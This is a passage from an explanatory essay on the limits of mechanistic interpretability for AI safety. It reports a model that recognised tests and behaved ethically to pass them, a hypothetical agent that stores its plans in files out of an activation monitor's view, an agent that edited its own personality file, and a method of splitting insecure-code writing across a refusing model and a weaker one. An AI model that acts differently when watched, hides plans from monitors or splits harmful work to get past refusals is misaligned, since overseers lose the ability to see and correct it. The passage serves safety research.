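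The team's main example of a success comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's interpretability researchers found a pattern of activations associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%.

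Here, looking inside a model helped with a problem about its surroundings. Järviniemi and colleagues could only search the models' reasoning for signs that the models had noticed a test, whereas Anthropic could partly remove the effect of noticing. But the 8% comes from an altered model and the particular tests Anthropic wrote, so it is not a rate for the model in use.

Leo Gao, who worked on the sparse Python network at OpenAI, defends the larger goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), while stressing that he speaks for himself. He compares partial methods to finding a bug by printing a few values from a program, and full understanding to using a debugger, which lets a programmer inspect everything and quickly see how many of her assumptions were wrong. He also thinks that understanding lasts longer than a safety method that works for unknown reasons, because someone who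 knows why a method works can better predict which changes to a model would break it.

Gao says the field has made measurable progress. In 2022, researchers explained how a small language model picks the right name in sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. Their explanation used more than two dozen attention heads, with 64 channels each, and left out the non-attention layers. OpenAI's sparse networks need only about half a dozen channels and units for behaviours that Gao judges roughly as complex. He admits the comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI trained new networks to be readable rather than explaining an existing one. He also says that every current method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests devised so far. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* calls the work "a very ambitious bet" and says that understanding the most powerful models is still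 a long way off.

A commenter on Gao's essay questioned what full understanding would be. No person can hold every detail of a large model in mind. A more modest goal is to be able to answer any particular question about the model, given enough time, but a perfect answer would still need an argument that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it. Effects like self-repair make such arguments difficult in practice. If the goal is only to give better answers than simpler methods do, the commenter saw little difference from what DeepMind does.

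The objection is right about perfect answers, so Gao's programme is unlikely to produce a guarantee for a large model soon. The two groups also differ in how long they are willing to wait for results. DeepMind's team recommends stopping after about two weeks to check whether an exploratory project is making progress. One researcher who replied to the team doubted that this suits important discoveries, since Newton probably couldn't have said in advance how a theory of mechanics would change the world. The team accepts that some people should follow their curiosity for longer, but thinks that too many already do.

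### When the model or its surroundings change

Some AI safety researchers also argue that safety claims based on mechanistic interpretability rely on two assumptions. The first is that the structure of AI systems will stay similar enough for today's methods to keep working. The second is that knowing this structure lets people reliably predict whether a system will be safe.

The structure could change if engineers adopt a new architecture. This has already happened on a small scale with Mamba, which updates a running summary of the text instead of using ordinary attention. Researchers later showed that Mamba's calculations amount to a hidden form of attention, but they still had to adapt the tools they had built for transformers. The change could be much larger if AI systems begin to design their own successors or the chips that run them. The critics cite Thompson's evolved circuit as a warning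 of how strange such designs can be.

A new scaffold can make an interpretability tool fail even if the model stays the same. Suppose researchers build an accurate detector for goals and plans in a model's activations. Developers then give the model an external memory, and the agent writes its plans to files and reads them back one step at a time. The whole plan may never be in the activations at once, so the detector could miss it. This example is hypothetical, but Jeong describes an agent that edited its own personality file, which shows that agents already store influential text outside their weights.

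Harm can also come from several models used together. Researchers have shown that someone can split the job of writing insecure code between a strong model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that doesn't refuse as reliably. The strong model does the difficult parts, which look innocent by themselves, and the weak one does the simple, harmful parts. A correct explanation of either model wouldn't reveal the plan.

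We can predict some things about an agent in a complicated environment without running it there. The file-server formula, for example, gives the risk for any failure rate, as long as we know how the model responds to an error. A related argument holds that running the agent may be the only way to find out what it will do. That may still hold for the exact course of a long run.

As a remedy, the critics propose a new form of theory, in which people describe an idea such as "deception" informally and AI systems turn it into a suitable exact definition for each new kind of network. They compare this to giving an AI instructions for writing a different email to each person, instead of having a computer insert each person's name into a fixed template. They admit that much of the proposal is speculative. It would also need a way to check the AI's definitions. Intervention tests could do some of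 that checking, but only if people already know what results to expect from a deceptive network.

DeepMind's team and Gao answer the worry about change differently. The team expects the first truly dangerous systems to resemble current language models, at least if they arrive soon, and considers studying the newest models a sensible policy even if they don't. Gao hopes that a deep enough understanding will carry over. Neither answer deals with the file of plans, because the network has not changed in that example, and researchers would have to look at the files as well.

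### Which criticisms are about levels

We can sort the criticisms by asking which would remain if researchers had a correct, readable explanation of a network that covered every possible input. Those that would remain are about something the network doesn't contain, and the others are about the network's scale or the effort needed to explain it.

| Criticism | Would it remain? | What it concerns |
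|---|---|---|
| No short account can capture so large a model | No | Scale |
| Explanations miss rare cases | No | Scale |
| It takes months to explain one behaviour | No | Cost |
| New architectures make old methods useless | Not for this network, but for the next one | Cost |
| An agent can keep its plans in files | Yes | Environment |
| Several models can do harm together | Yes | Environment |
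| Rounding and faulty server software change replies | Yes | Hardware and the software that runs on it |

By this test, all of Hendrycks and Hiscott's objections to the field concern scale or effort. Their remedy addresses this by studying larger parts, which leaves fewer to explain. The worry about changing systems is only partly of this kind. A new architecture means doing the work again, but a new scaffold can make an explanation fail even though it is still correct about the network.

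The criticisms about levels matter more for some aims than for others. It doesn't matter to a biologist who wants to know how a model recognises a protein if the model's answers depend slightly on the server's batch size. But a company that puts an agent in charge of its files has to consider both the files and the server.

They may also be easier to answer than the criticisms about scale. People write scaffolds in ordinary programming languages, so a programmer can read one in full, which nobody can usefully do with billions of weights. Gringras, for example, traced most of map-reduce's low safety scores to a single step. Ayonrinde and Jaburi see room for a new field that explains whole systems and could build on mechanistic interpretability. They note that benchmark designers already do some of this work. Explaining the agent that keeps its plans in files would take both kinds of researcher,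 one to trace the text from file to prompt and one to find out what the network does with it.
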